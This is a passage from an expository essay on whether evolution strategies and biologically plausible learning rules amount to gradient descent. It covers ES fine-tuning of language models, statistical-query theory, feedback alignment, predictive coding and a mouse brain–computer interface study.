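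2. In the product of ε₁ and ε, the first entry is ε₁², which averages 1.
3. Every other entry is ε₁ times an unrelated random number, so it averages 0, with a variance of 1.
4. Averaging n trials leaves the first entry near 1 and cuts the variance of the others to 1/n. There are d − 1 of them, so the sideways part of the estimate has a length of about √((d − 1)/n).
5. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the useful part divided by the whole length, which is about √(n/(n + d)).

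With a million weights and a thousand trials, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.03, an angle of 88 degrees. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take more than four million trials. Averaging only the changes that helped would take about three times as many trials for the same accuracy, because it ignores the failures and how much each success helped.

### Evolution strategies on language models

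*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used trial and error to train a language model with billions of weights, with thirty trials per step. The formula above suggests that thirty would be far too few for a model of that size. Researchers had long assumed that even much smaller networks needed thousands of trials per step, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) recounts.

Their method is an evolution strategy (ES). In each round, the computer makes 30 copies of one model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the same problems. It converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies the copy's noise by that number, and averages the results across copies. It then multiplies this average by a step size and adds it to the original model's weights. The average is the covariance term of the Price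 equation, with scores in place of fitness, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that score a model's answers and use backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES scored highest on all seven models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. It raised the smallest model's score from 0.1 to 14.4 percent correct, while the best reinforcement learning result for that model was 0.5 percent. On a model with 7 billion weights, ES scored 66.8 percent and the best reinforcement learning result was 55.1 percent. Every method used the same number of training problems. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning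 separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them.

ES had a smaller lead in a later comparison. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer model with 4 billion weights. On Countdown, it scored 75.1 percent after 100 rounds of ES and 78.6 percent after 300, compared with 74.5 percent with GRPO. On chemistry questions, ES was behind GRPO after 100 rounds and slightly ahead after 300. So trial and error can compete with backpropagation at this stage of training, although the size of its advantage depends on the set-up.

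In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) ran the trials with much less computation. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary ES draws almost 17 million random numbers per copy. Their version can draw two lists of 4,096 and multiply them to fill the table. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that this shortcut adds only about 0.1 percent to the sampling variance for tables of that width in a simplified model. Sarkar and colleagues used it on a model with 14 billion weights, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13 to 30 percent.

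### Why thirty trials can be enough

The cosine formula is still correct for these models. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with 7 billion weights and 30 trials, each step moves the model about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it. But this sideways movement does little harm if the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

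In their model, the expected gain from a step has two parts. Movement along the gradient improves the score by an amount that hardly depends on the number of trials. Sideways movement lowers it by α²C/(2N), where α is the step size, N the number of trials and C the total curvature over all directions. Suppose 30 trials give a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 1. Another 30 trials would halve the penalty but raise the net gain only from 9 to 9.5. Dailey and colleagues tested this on a Sudoku task by drawing 30 separate updates for each of several values of N. The average gain rose with the number of trials and levelled off at around 30, even though the updates kept getting shorter.

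The number of trials needed therefore depends on the total curvature and not directly on the number of weights. Liang, Song and colleagues argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) that a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues had guessed something similar, based on an earlier result. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) that adjusting a pretrained model in relatively few dimensions can work as well as adjusting all its weights.

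Dailey and colleagues also found that for long stretches of training, all 30 noisy copies did worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Random changes to billions of weights all have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount, and the remaining differences between the scores still reflect the gradient. A rule that accepts only mutants better than their parent, like the strict rule Whitelam and colleagues analysed, would have rejected every copy and made no progress during those stretches. ES can continue because it compares the copies with one another and moves the model away from the noise in the worse ones.

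In Dailey and colleagues' model, the sideways parts average to zero, so the average step still points along the gradient. Their equations therefore suggest that ES finds the gradient direction by a different method, which is a smaller departure from gradient descent than the paradigm shift they describe.

#### The role of pretraining

All the language models above had already been pretrained by backpropagation, which may be why so few trials were enough. Gan and Isola (2026) argue in *Neural Thickets* that improved versions of a large pretrained model are common very close to its weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated their search on school mathematics problems. The search made 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the best 20 and tested them on new problems. It found changes that still helped in 12 of the models.

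*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) suggests that some of these gains may have a simpler cause, selection among varied outputs. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed random bias to the scores from which the model picks each token. Choosing the best of the resulting variants and combining their answers by vote also improves results substantially. However, the paper doesn't rule out that the region around the pretrained weights is unusually favourable.

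Larger models don't seem to need more trials. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion weights needed at least 32 copies per round for its progress to last. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about as well with 16 copies as with 64.

Training from scratch took much more computation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model entirely by ES, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest population did far worse than the larger ones. The largest reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks had different designs and stored their numbers in different formats. Still, the fine-tuning results give no reason to think that thirty trials per step could have trained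 these language models from scratch.

### Similar scores, different weights

Hoy and colleagues examined where the two methods had taken the weights after training one model on four tasks in turn:

| After all four tasks | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original weights | 173 | 1.84 |
| Weights changed by at most 0.00001 | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge test (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
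| Instruction-following test (79.7% before training) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Most of the distance the weights move under ES comes from a random walk. In a round with a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies, each weight moves by about 0.00014 in a random direction. Over 100 rounds these moves partly cancel, leaving a change of about 0.0014 per weight. Across 4 billion weights, the total distance is about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 for ES after the first task, and 1.00 for GRPO.

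The changes the two methods made to the weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.0001. But when Hoy and colleagues gradually blended one set of weights into the other, performance never collapsed. The two solutions lie on the same broad plateau, and ES had mostly drifted across it.

That wandering can affect abilities the training score doesn't measure. Models trained with ES lost almost four percentage points on general knowledge, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports more forgetting under ES than under GRPO. But backpropagation doesn't always do better. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the training included a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model, while those trained with ES never did, even without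 a penalty.

They attribute this to ES raising the average score of many slightly altered copies of the current model, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little. If so, the difference comes partly from what each method optimizes, and not only from how it does so. GRPO also estimates its gradient from sampled answers, and Hoy and colleagues ran it with a refined optimizer, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backpropagation.

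### What selection and SGD can learn

Computer scientists have also asked what each process could learn even with ample resources. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes a model of evolution that Leslie Valiant proposed for this purpose. In this model, an ideal function gives the best response, +1 or −1, to every situation an organism might face, and a genome encodes a function that also responds with +1 or −1. The genome's performance is its response multiplied by the ideal response, averaged over situations. It is 1 if the genome always responds correctly and 0 if it is right half the time.

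In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection favours those that perform better on a limited sample of situations. A class of functions is *evolvable* if this process can get close to any function in the class without the number of generations or variants growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those learnable from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a function φ and receives the approximate average of φ(x) times f(x), where f is the ideal function and x is a situation. So the learner finds out roughly how well a guess performs overall, but never the right response in a particular situation. Half of the proof is easy, since a learner can simulate evolution by making a query for each mutant. For the other half, Feldman constructed genomes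 and mutations that simulate the queries.

#### The parity function

Performance alone can't guide selection toward a parity function. A parity function selects some of the bits in its input, and its value depends on whether an odd or even number of those bits are 1. Suppose the input has three bits and the function uses the first and third. A guess that it uses only the first is right whenever the third bit is 0, which is half the time. Every other wrong choice of bits is also right half the time, so selection has no slope to follow toward the correct one. With 30 bits, there are more than a billion possible choices.

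More elaborate queries don't help much. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most a million of those correlations can reach 0.001. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ parity functions, so almost every answer will be close to zero.

The problem is easy to solve from individual examples. If the input 100 gives "odd", the function uses the first bit, and if 010 gives "even", it doesn't use the second. Inputs with several 1s give equations that combine those bits, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to work out which of the n bits the function uses.

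Other functions are easier for selection to find. According to *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), Valiant proved that when all inputs are equally likely, rules such as "the first and second bits are both 1" are evolvable, while parity functions aren't. A genome that always answers "yes" matches this two-bit rule a quarter of the time, and one that checks only the first bit matches it three quarters of the time, so selection can find the rule one bit at a time.

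#### When gradients reveal more

Gradient descent on all the data at once has the same limitation as selection. With squared error, a weight's slope is proportional to the average of the network's error times the weight's effect on the output. The right answers enter this average only through their product with that effect, so the slope depends on them only through a correlational query. Backpropagation answers one such query for every weight in a single pass, which takes much less computation than answering them one at a time. But if the slopes are only approximate, selection can obtain the same kind of information.

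SGD can go beyond statistical queries because it computes each step from a few examples, but only if the gradients are precise enough for the batch size. Abbe and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, studied queries that average over a small batch of b examples. The share of a batch with some yes-or-no property is always a multiple of 1/b, so an answer with an error below 1/(2b) reveals the exact count. With a batch of 100, the error has to be below 0.005. They prove that a learner with answers this precise can recover whole examples bit by bit and learn anything that can be learned from examples, including parity.

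This result is about what a specially designed learner could do. It doesn't imply that an ordinary network will learn a parity function of a hundred bits.

Valiant's model also leaves out much of biology, including competition that changes organisms' fitness and the mixing of genomes. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that Feldman's result still holds when the ideal function changes slowly. But Feldman's construction may need genomes as complex as a general computer circuit, according to *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013), and nothing guarantees that real DNA and mutations could implement it.

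For the question of route, the theory's most important omission is the amount of computation a method needs. Under the theory, a method counts as feasible if that amount grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, so a method that takes a billion times as long because the network has a billion weights can still count as feasible.

### One computation or two

Backpropagation and random trials can be seen as one computation because they differ only in degree. With enough trials, the estimate gets as close to the gradient as anyone likes. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average ES update approaches the exact gradient if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows. Mathematical results that depend only on the average direction then apply to both methods. That may be enough to justify Buckman in equating backpropagation with evolution.

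But a gradual transition doesn't make the two ends the same, as the example of Blass's exam papers showed. Real training also happens far from the limit. Dailey and colleagues used noise more than 80 times larger than 1/√d, and 30 trials for 7 billion weights, so most of the change in the weights came from the random trials rather than the gradient. And the two routes don't always provide the same information, because precise gradients on small batches can reveal individual examples, while a score for overall performance can't.

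The second case is stronger if "the same computation" means that the steps are the same. Backpropagation and selection can both be gradient methods when their average steps follow a gradient, but they don't take the same route. The difference also matters for predicting what a trained system will do outside its training task, because the objective barely constrains the sideways changes, and those changes can still make the system lose other abilities.

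## How synapses could follow a gradient

If a brain follows a gradient, each synapse has to get the information it needs from signals that physically reach it, whereas a computer can look up any weight in a network at any time. In the small network, changing w₁ correctly requires two numbers. One is the input of 2, which the synapse already carries. The other is the hidden neuron's error of −12, which is the output's slope of −4 times w₂.

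### The objections to backpropagation

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, was an early critic. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most of these networks "unrealistic in important respects". He and others raised four main objections:

1. *Mirrored weights.* Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, so the error would have to return through a second connection. That connection would also need a strength of 3, and would have to change whenever w₂ did. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987.
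2. *Signed errors.* An error can be negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second. The error also has to change the hidden neuron's synapses without being mistaken for the neuron's ordinary activity.
3. *Separate phases.* A computer finishes the forward pass, stores every neuron's value, and then runs the backward pass. A brain receives new input all the time, so a neuron may be responding to something else by the time its error arrives.
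4. *Errors carried back through time.* If a network's output depends on earlier inputs, engineers use backpropagation through time, which stores the history of the network's activity and goes through it in reverse.

Some chemical signals travel backward along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) say in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that these signals are orders of magnitude too slow for backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists another problem, which is that neurons communicate in spikes, and spikes have no well-defined slope.

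These objections apply to only one way of getting the −12. A brain that got it another way could still follow the gradient, at least roughly.

### Random variation and reward

One way needs no backward connections at all. Suppose the hidden neuron's value happens to rise by 0.001. The loss falls by about 0.012, and dividing the second number by the first gives −12. The usual learning rule based on this idea is

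Δw = η(R − R̄)ξx

Here η is the step size, R is the reward, R̄ is its usual level, ξ is the neuron's random deviation and x is the input to the synapse. If a neuron was more active than usual and the reward was better than usual, its active synapses get stronger. The brain would only have to broadcast one number, R − R̄, and dopamine is a plausible carrier for it. The average change follows the gradient if the deviations are small and independent.

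Like evolution strategies, the rule needs a great many trials to estimate the gradient accurately. Varying neurons instead of synapses helps, because there are far fewer neurons, but a large network would still learn slowly.

*Diffusing Blame* (2026) reports that rules of this kind can solve simple decision tasks, but that nobody has demonstrated them with deep networks on standard tests of continuous movement control. A reward signal might be enough to adjust skills a brain already has, much as evolution strategies can adjust pretrained language models, but this would not explain how the cortex first acquired those skills.

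### Random feedback connections

Lillicrap and colleagues kept the backward connections but dropped the requirement that they mirror the forward ones. Let e be the list of errors at the network's output, x the input and W the table of weights from the hidden layer to the output. Backpropagation changes the first layer of weights in proportion to Wᵀexᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are exchanged. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces Wᵀ with B, a table of random numbers that never changes.

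This can only help if the signal Be is, on average, within 90 degrees of the correct signal Wᵀe. At first it usually isn't, because a random direction in a large network is almost perpendicular to any other. But the forward weights change during learning until the random feedback becomes useful.

In the small network, B is a single number b. If b is 1, the hidden neuron receives an error of −4 instead of −12. Its weight changes too little but in the right direction, and the network learns without trouble. If b is −1, the error has the wrong sign. With very small steps, the following happens:

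1. w₁ falls when it should rise, and the loss increases.
2. Eventually w₁ becomes negative, which makes the hidden value negative too.
3. The change in w₂ is proportional to the hidden value, so w₂ now falls as well, until it is also negative.
4. Now w₂ and b have the same sign, so the feedback pushes w₁ the right way.

The loss climbs from 4 to about 121, then falls to zero with the weights near (−2.83, −0.88). During the climb, the updates aren't gradient descent under any metric, because they increase the loss.

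In Lillicrap and colleagues' larger networks, the angle between the error signals from feedback alignment and backpropagation started near 90 degrees and soon shrank, but it never reached zero. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for backpropagation.

Feedback alignment did less well on harder problems. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues found in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that variants of the method were significantly worse than backpropagation at recognising objects in the CIFAR and ImageNet photographs. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that the method gets worse as networks get deeper.

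Another option is for the feedback connections to learn. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways this could happen. In one, the forward and feedback connections always change by the same amount, and both decay slowly. If they lose 1 percent per step, an initial difference of 2 between them shrinks to about 0.013 after 500 steps. But something then has to make identical changes to two separate synapses, which is similar to the original problem.

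A more recent method uses noise. Random fluctuations in one neuron pass through the forward connection to the next, and the stronger the connection, the more the second neuron's activity correlates with those fluctuations. A feedback synapse between the same two neurons can use this correlation to adjust its strength. So weight transport no longer looks like a decisive objection, although we don't know whether the cortex uses any of these solutions.

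### Comparing two states of the network

Other proposals do without a separate error signal. In 2020, Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that feedback connections may change neurons' activity, and that synapses could use the differences to approximate the errors.

Suppose the small network's output neuron first settles on its prediction, and the actual outcome then raises its activity by 0.02. A feedback connection of strength 3 in turn raises the hidden neuron's activity by 0.06. Each synapse multiplies the rise in the neuron after it by the activity of the neuron before it. That gives 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 for w₁ and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for w₂, the same six-to-one ratio as the gradient. A negative error is a fall in activity, so no neuron has to fire at a negative rate.

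In equilibrium propagation, a later version of an idea from the Boltzmann machine of 1985, the network settles once by itself and once with its output pulled slightly toward the right answer. Each synapse changes in proportion to the product of its two neurons' activities in the second state minus their product in the first. As the pull gets weaker, the change divided by the strength of the pull approaches the exact gradient.

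The method needs feedback weights that match the forward ones and an input that stays the same while the network settles. Noise in real neurons could also mask a very weak pull.

#### O'Reilly's account of the cortex

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, claims that only one current theory is adequate at all three of Marr's levels, and that it is a theory of this kind. He has worked on it since the 1990s. He proposes that the cortex constantly predicts what will happen next and learns from the difference between prediction and outcome:

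1. Many fairly weak connections from the cortex produce a prediction in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain.
2. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a few very strong connections from lower cortical areas fire in a burst and replace the prediction with what actually happened.
3. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex, one after the other, and connections within the cortex spread the change.
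4. Each synapse strengthens if activity rose from the first state to the second and weakens if it fell.

For the last step, a synapse has to compare current activity with recent activity. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes do this. Both respond to calcium, but CaMKII, which strengthens synapses, would respond quickly, while DAPK1, which weakens them, would respond slowly. When activity rises, CaMKII would respond before DAPK1 catches up, and the synapse would strengthen.

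He cites an experiment on pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation. The experimenters drove both neurons at one rate for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or a different rate for another 100, and repeated this ten times. The synapse strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 spikes a second, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and showed no net change when it stayed at 25 or 50. Hebb's rule predicts the most strengthening at a constant 50, because the two neurons were most active together then.

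This is good evidence that these synapses respond to changes in activity. But the experimenters chose the changes, so the result doesn't show that such changes carry error signals from elsewhere in the network in a living brain, as the theory requires.

### Errors in dendrites and bursts

Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that neurons can keep errors separate from activity because they have distinct parts. In the simplest model, a dendrite receives the ordinary input and predicts how strongly the cell body will fire, while a teaching signal acts on the cell body directly. Each synapse on the dendrite changes by

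ΔW ∝ (actual firing − predicted firing) × input

If the dendrite predicts 10 spikes a second, active synapses get stronger when the cell body fires 12 and weaker when it fires 8. This requires the synapse to detect both the predicted and the actual rate. There is evidence that spikes travel back from the cell body into the dendrites and affect plasticity there, but nobody has measured whether synapses follow this rule.

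A deep network also needs a teaching signal for its hidden neurons. In a model that João Sacramento and colleagues published in 2018, each hidden neuron receives feedback from the next area on a separate dendrite. Nearby inhibitory neurons learn to predict that feedback and cancel it. When the next area is pulled toward a right answer, its activity no longer matches the prediction, and what remains uncancelled on the dendrite is the error. If errors are small and the feedback weights match the forward ones, the resulting changes approximate backpropagation. (Researchers have since looked for such signals in the dendrites of mice.)

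The cancellation has to be very accurate. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) simulated models of this kind in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* and found that they did poorly when errors had to pass through more than two areas. In their alternative, a second population of neurons carries only errors, passing them from area to area alongside the ordinary activity. This model did as well as backpropagation when networks with up to five areas had to imitate other networks of the same design.

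Max and colleagues simplified their model in two ways. They let error neurons have negative outputs, which leaves the signed-error objection open, and they set the feedback weights to a noisy copy of the forward weights instead of simulating how the feedback weights would be learned. Their networks' performance didn't depend on how closely the weight changes matched those of backpropagation, which suggests that a rule can differ from the gradient without learning any worse.

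O'Reilly doubts that error neurons exist in the form these models need, because cortical neurons are so densely interconnected that it would be hard to keep errors and activity separate. Max and colleagues cite recordings from many cortical areas in which upper-layer neurons respond when what happens differs from what the animal expects. But these neurons may respond to surprise without sending other neurons the errors needed for backpropagation.

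A single neuron might also signal both activity and error. Cortical neurons fire single spikes and rapid bursts. In the burst models that von Hünerbein and colleagues review, the total number of these events represents activity, and the share that are bursts represents the error. If 20 percent of a neuron's events are normally bursts, then 26 bursts in 100 events would mean an error of +6, and 15 would mean −5. Some synapses respond about equally to single spikes and bursts, and others respond mainly to bursts, so the receiving neurons could separate the two signals.

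The original version needs a separate phase to measure how often each neuron normally bursts. Full simulations with spikes have only handled very small problems. The models that learned to classify images used smoothly varying averages instead of spikes.

### Errors that arrive late

A neuron's voltage takes time to respond to its input, and the delays add up over several layers. By the time an error gets back to a synapse, the activity that caused it may be over. Suppose a neuron has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and its input rises steadily by 1 unit per millisecond. Its voltage then lags 10 units behind the input. The lag disappears if the neuron's output depends on its voltage plus 10 times the voltage's rate of change.

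Some real neurons do respond in advance like this, and von Hünerbein and colleagues describe models that use these early responses to avoid separate phases. To learn from events further in the past, the models combine neurons that respond late, which serve as a short-term memory, with error neurons that respond early by the same amount. The error neurons estimate future errors from current trends, so the network doesn't have to replay its history in reverse. The estimates are timed correctly, but their size is wrong because a circuit can't measure errors that haven't happened yet.

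In other models, each synapse keeps a fading record of its recent activity, called an eligibility trace, until an error or reward arrives. These models also avoid the replay, but they leave out part of the true gradient. This objection has the least complete answer of the four.

### Predictive coding networks

The proposals so far try to deliver the errors of backpropagation. In a predictive coding network, neurons also adjust their activity to reduce the errors before any synapse changes. (Some researchers use predictive coding as a theory of perception and thought as well.)

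Each layer has some neurons that represent values and others that represent errors. An error is the difference between a value and the prediction of it from the previous layer. In the small network, the errors are ε₁ = h − w₁x at the hidden neuron and ε₂ = y − w₂h at the output. Half the sum of their squares is called the energy. Learning from one example takes three steps:

1. The input is fixed at 2 and the output at the right answer, 5.
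2. The hidden value h moves until the energy is as low as possible. The input predicts that h will be 1, but an output of 5 would require 5/3, or about 1.67. It settles at 1.6, which leaves errors of 0.6 and 0.2.
3. Each weight changes by a step size α times the error after it times the activity before it. That is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2α for w₁ and 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32α for w₂.

Every synapse uses only quantities from the neurons it connects. But the ratio of the two changes is 3.75 to one instead of six to one, so this isn't exactly backpropagation. The two agree under any of these conditions:

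- *The target is very close to the prediction.* With the output fixed at 3.02 instead of 5, the changes are 0.012α and about 0.002α, almost exactly six to one.
- *The predictions stay fixed while the errors spread.* The errors are then 2 at the output and 3 × 2 = 6 at the hidden neuron, and the changes are 12α and 2α. This is exactly backpropagation for half the squared error.
- *The weights change during the first few steps of settling,* before the activity has moved far, provided the steps have the right size and timing.

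Predictive coding has a weight transport problem too, because the connection that carries the output error back to the hidden neuron must also have a strength of 3. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rule changes both connections equally, so they stay equal if they start equal. With some decay, they can become equal even if they start out different.

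### Settling the activity first

Many theorists treated the shift in activity as a defect and tried to suppress it to bring their models closer to backpropagation. Song and colleagues argue that the shift is how the brain learns. In their account, which they call prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity it should have had, and the synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time.

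In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but can't hear the water. Suppose one hidden neuron connects the sight to both expectations, all three weights are 1, and the step size is 0.2. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
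| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight to the hidden neuron, which also makes the bear expect less salmon. In prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first settles at two thirds of its normal activity. This would predict too little smell, so the network strengthens the neuron's connection to smell in the same step, which offsets most of the harm. Prospective configuration therefore preserves more of what the bear already knew, although backpropagation reduces the total error more in this step.

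Target propagation, an older family of methods, also works out what the hidden neurons should have done, by sending the right answer backward through an approximate inverse of the forward connections. In the small network, it would set the hidden neuron's target at about 1.67, close to the 1.6 at which predictive coding settles. If w₂ were larger, a smaller change in the hidden neuron would correct the output, so target propagation would change the neuron less, while backpropagation would send it a larger error.

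#### Is this still gradient descent?

Song and colleagues' principle follows a gradient if the activity h settles completely, although it works differently from backpropagation and they present the difference as fundamental. At the lowest energy, a tiny change in h makes no difference to the energy. The slope of the settled energy with respect to a weight is therefore the same whether or not h readjusts when the weight changes, and the learning rule follows that slope.

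For the small network, the settled energy is (5 − 2w₁w₂)²/(2(1 + w₂²)). Its slopes at the starting weights are −1.2 and −0.32, which match the changes above. Like the ordinary loss, the settled energy is zero whenever the network's answer is right, but it has a different shape elsewhere. So prospective configuration in this kind of network meets the requirement about direction, for an objective that one can write down in advance. A brain that learned this way would be doing gradient descent without backpropagation, on the settled energy rather than the output error.

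#### The behavioural evidence

Song and colleagues compared the two principles with existing data from people and animals. In one experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a period with no force, some people did a single trial in which the background was red but the force was the one previously paired with blue. This changed how they moved the next time the background was blue.

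A simple network trained by backpropagation can't learn this. The neuron for the blue context is inactive during the red trial, so the slopes of its outgoing weights are zero. In prospective configuration, the familiar force partly activates that neuron as the network settles, so its connections can change.

In the second experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay off. Brain scans suggested that after an unrewarded choice, people lowered their estimate of that option's value and raised their estimate of the other's. A network with one hidden neuron representing which option was better reproduced this when trained with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation. Prospective configuration, but not backpropagation, also reproduced data from conditioning experiments in which animals learned about absent stimuli.

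The results show that people and animals use feedback to work out what situation they are in, and that this affects what they learn. The results are weaker evidence about how synapses change, because the backpropagation networks in the comparison had no way to revise their activity after feedback. A network with recurrent connections and a memory might infer the situation through its activity even if backpropagation had trained its weights, much as a language model does with in-context learning.

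### Performance on hard tasks

Song and colleagues also report that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the network updated after every example, had little data, or had to alternate between tasks. It also did better on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. But most of these networks had only 32 neurons in each hidden layer, because larger ones did well on the clothing images used in these tests with either rule. Each update also usually took around 60 settling steps, which is a lot of computation on a computer, though a physical system that settles by itself might do it quickly.

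None of the brain-like learning rules described here has been demonstrated at close to the scale of a modern language model. Backpropagation is still the state of the art for training artificial networks, according to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025). *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* finds that alternatives usually give up some combination of scale, performance, depth and generality.

O'Reilly thinks the strongest argument that the cortex approximates backpropagation is that the cortex learns very hard things, and no learning method other than backpropagation has come close to doing so. But Song and colleagues think the brain probably uses something better, because people need far fewer examples than backpropagation does and don't lose old knowledge so easily.

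O'Reilly's argument counts against purely Hebbian learning, which has no way to assign credit across many layers. It is less help in choosing among the other proposals, because the impressive results come from exact backpropagation on computers. Theorists still have to show that the approximations neurons could carry out, including O'Reilly's, would work at that scale.

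## What measurements of learning brains show

To test whether a brain follows a gradient, an experimenter needs to know which way the gradient points. In an ordinary task such as practising the piano, many neurons change their activity, but no one can tell whether more firing in a particular neuron would improve the playing. A brain–computer interface avoids this problem because it records some neurons and uses their activity to control something outside the body, such as a picture on a screen, through a formula the experimenters wrote. The formula gives the slope of performance with respect to each recorded neuron's activity.

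### Opposite signals in mouse dendrites

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025; final version in *Nature*, February 2026) used this method to look for neuron-specific teaching signals in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. In each of six mice, they picked eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Activity in one group, P+, turned a striped pattern on a screen toward horizontal, and activity in the other, P−, turned it back toward vertical. The mouse got a drop of sugar water if it raised the difference in activity between the groups to a target level within 28 seconds. The researchers set the target at a level that the mouse's ordinary brain activity would have reached in about half the trials.

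The mice succeeded in 63 percent of trials over the first eight days and 80 percent over the last six. They improved mostly by quieting the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

Each of these neurons has a long trunk that rises from the cell body to dendrites near the surface of the cortex, where feedback from other areas arrives. The researchers measured calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, near the bottom of the trunk and higher up. Most events appeared in both places, so a strong signal high on the trunk might only mean that the cell body was very active. To correct for this, they calculated the usual upper signal for each size of lower signal and subtracted it from the measured upper signal. If a certain lower signal usually comes with an upper signal of 10 units, an event with 12 units counts as +2 and one with 8 counts as −2.

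They then compared periods when the pattern was turning toward the target with periods when it was turning away. These are the average differences, in standard deviations:

| | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The signal was higher in P+ dendrites when the error was falling and higher in P− dendrites when it was rising. If the brain had broadcast one signal to all these neurons, it would have risen and fallen together in both groups. Location can't explain the difference, because the two groups were mixed together and neurons were assigned to them at random. The groups were also equally active on the first day. They differed systematically only in their effect on the pattern, and that effect existed only because of the experimenters' formula. So the mouse's brain must have picked up something about what each group did.

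The effect is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, although all six mice showed it. A computer used the dendritic signals of all the recorded neurons to predict, in the last two seconds of a trial, whether the mouse was about to succeed. It was right only 57 percent of the time.

In a second group of mice, the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that suppress the upper dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice's success rate in the last six days was 56 percent, not reliably above chance. This shows that learning needed something the inhibition removed, but that may not have been the opposite signals, because the inhibition also cut the rate of events near the cell body by about four fifths. The researchers had reset the target to suit the lower activity, so the task was no harder, but cortex this quiet might learn badly for other reasons.

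### Teaching a neuron or driving it

The opposite signals could also have helped the mouse turn the pattern without playing any role in learning. The experiment was set up so that P+ activity reduces the error. An input that excites P+ neurons through their upper dendrites would therefore tend to be strong when the error is falling, even in a mouse that had stopped learning.

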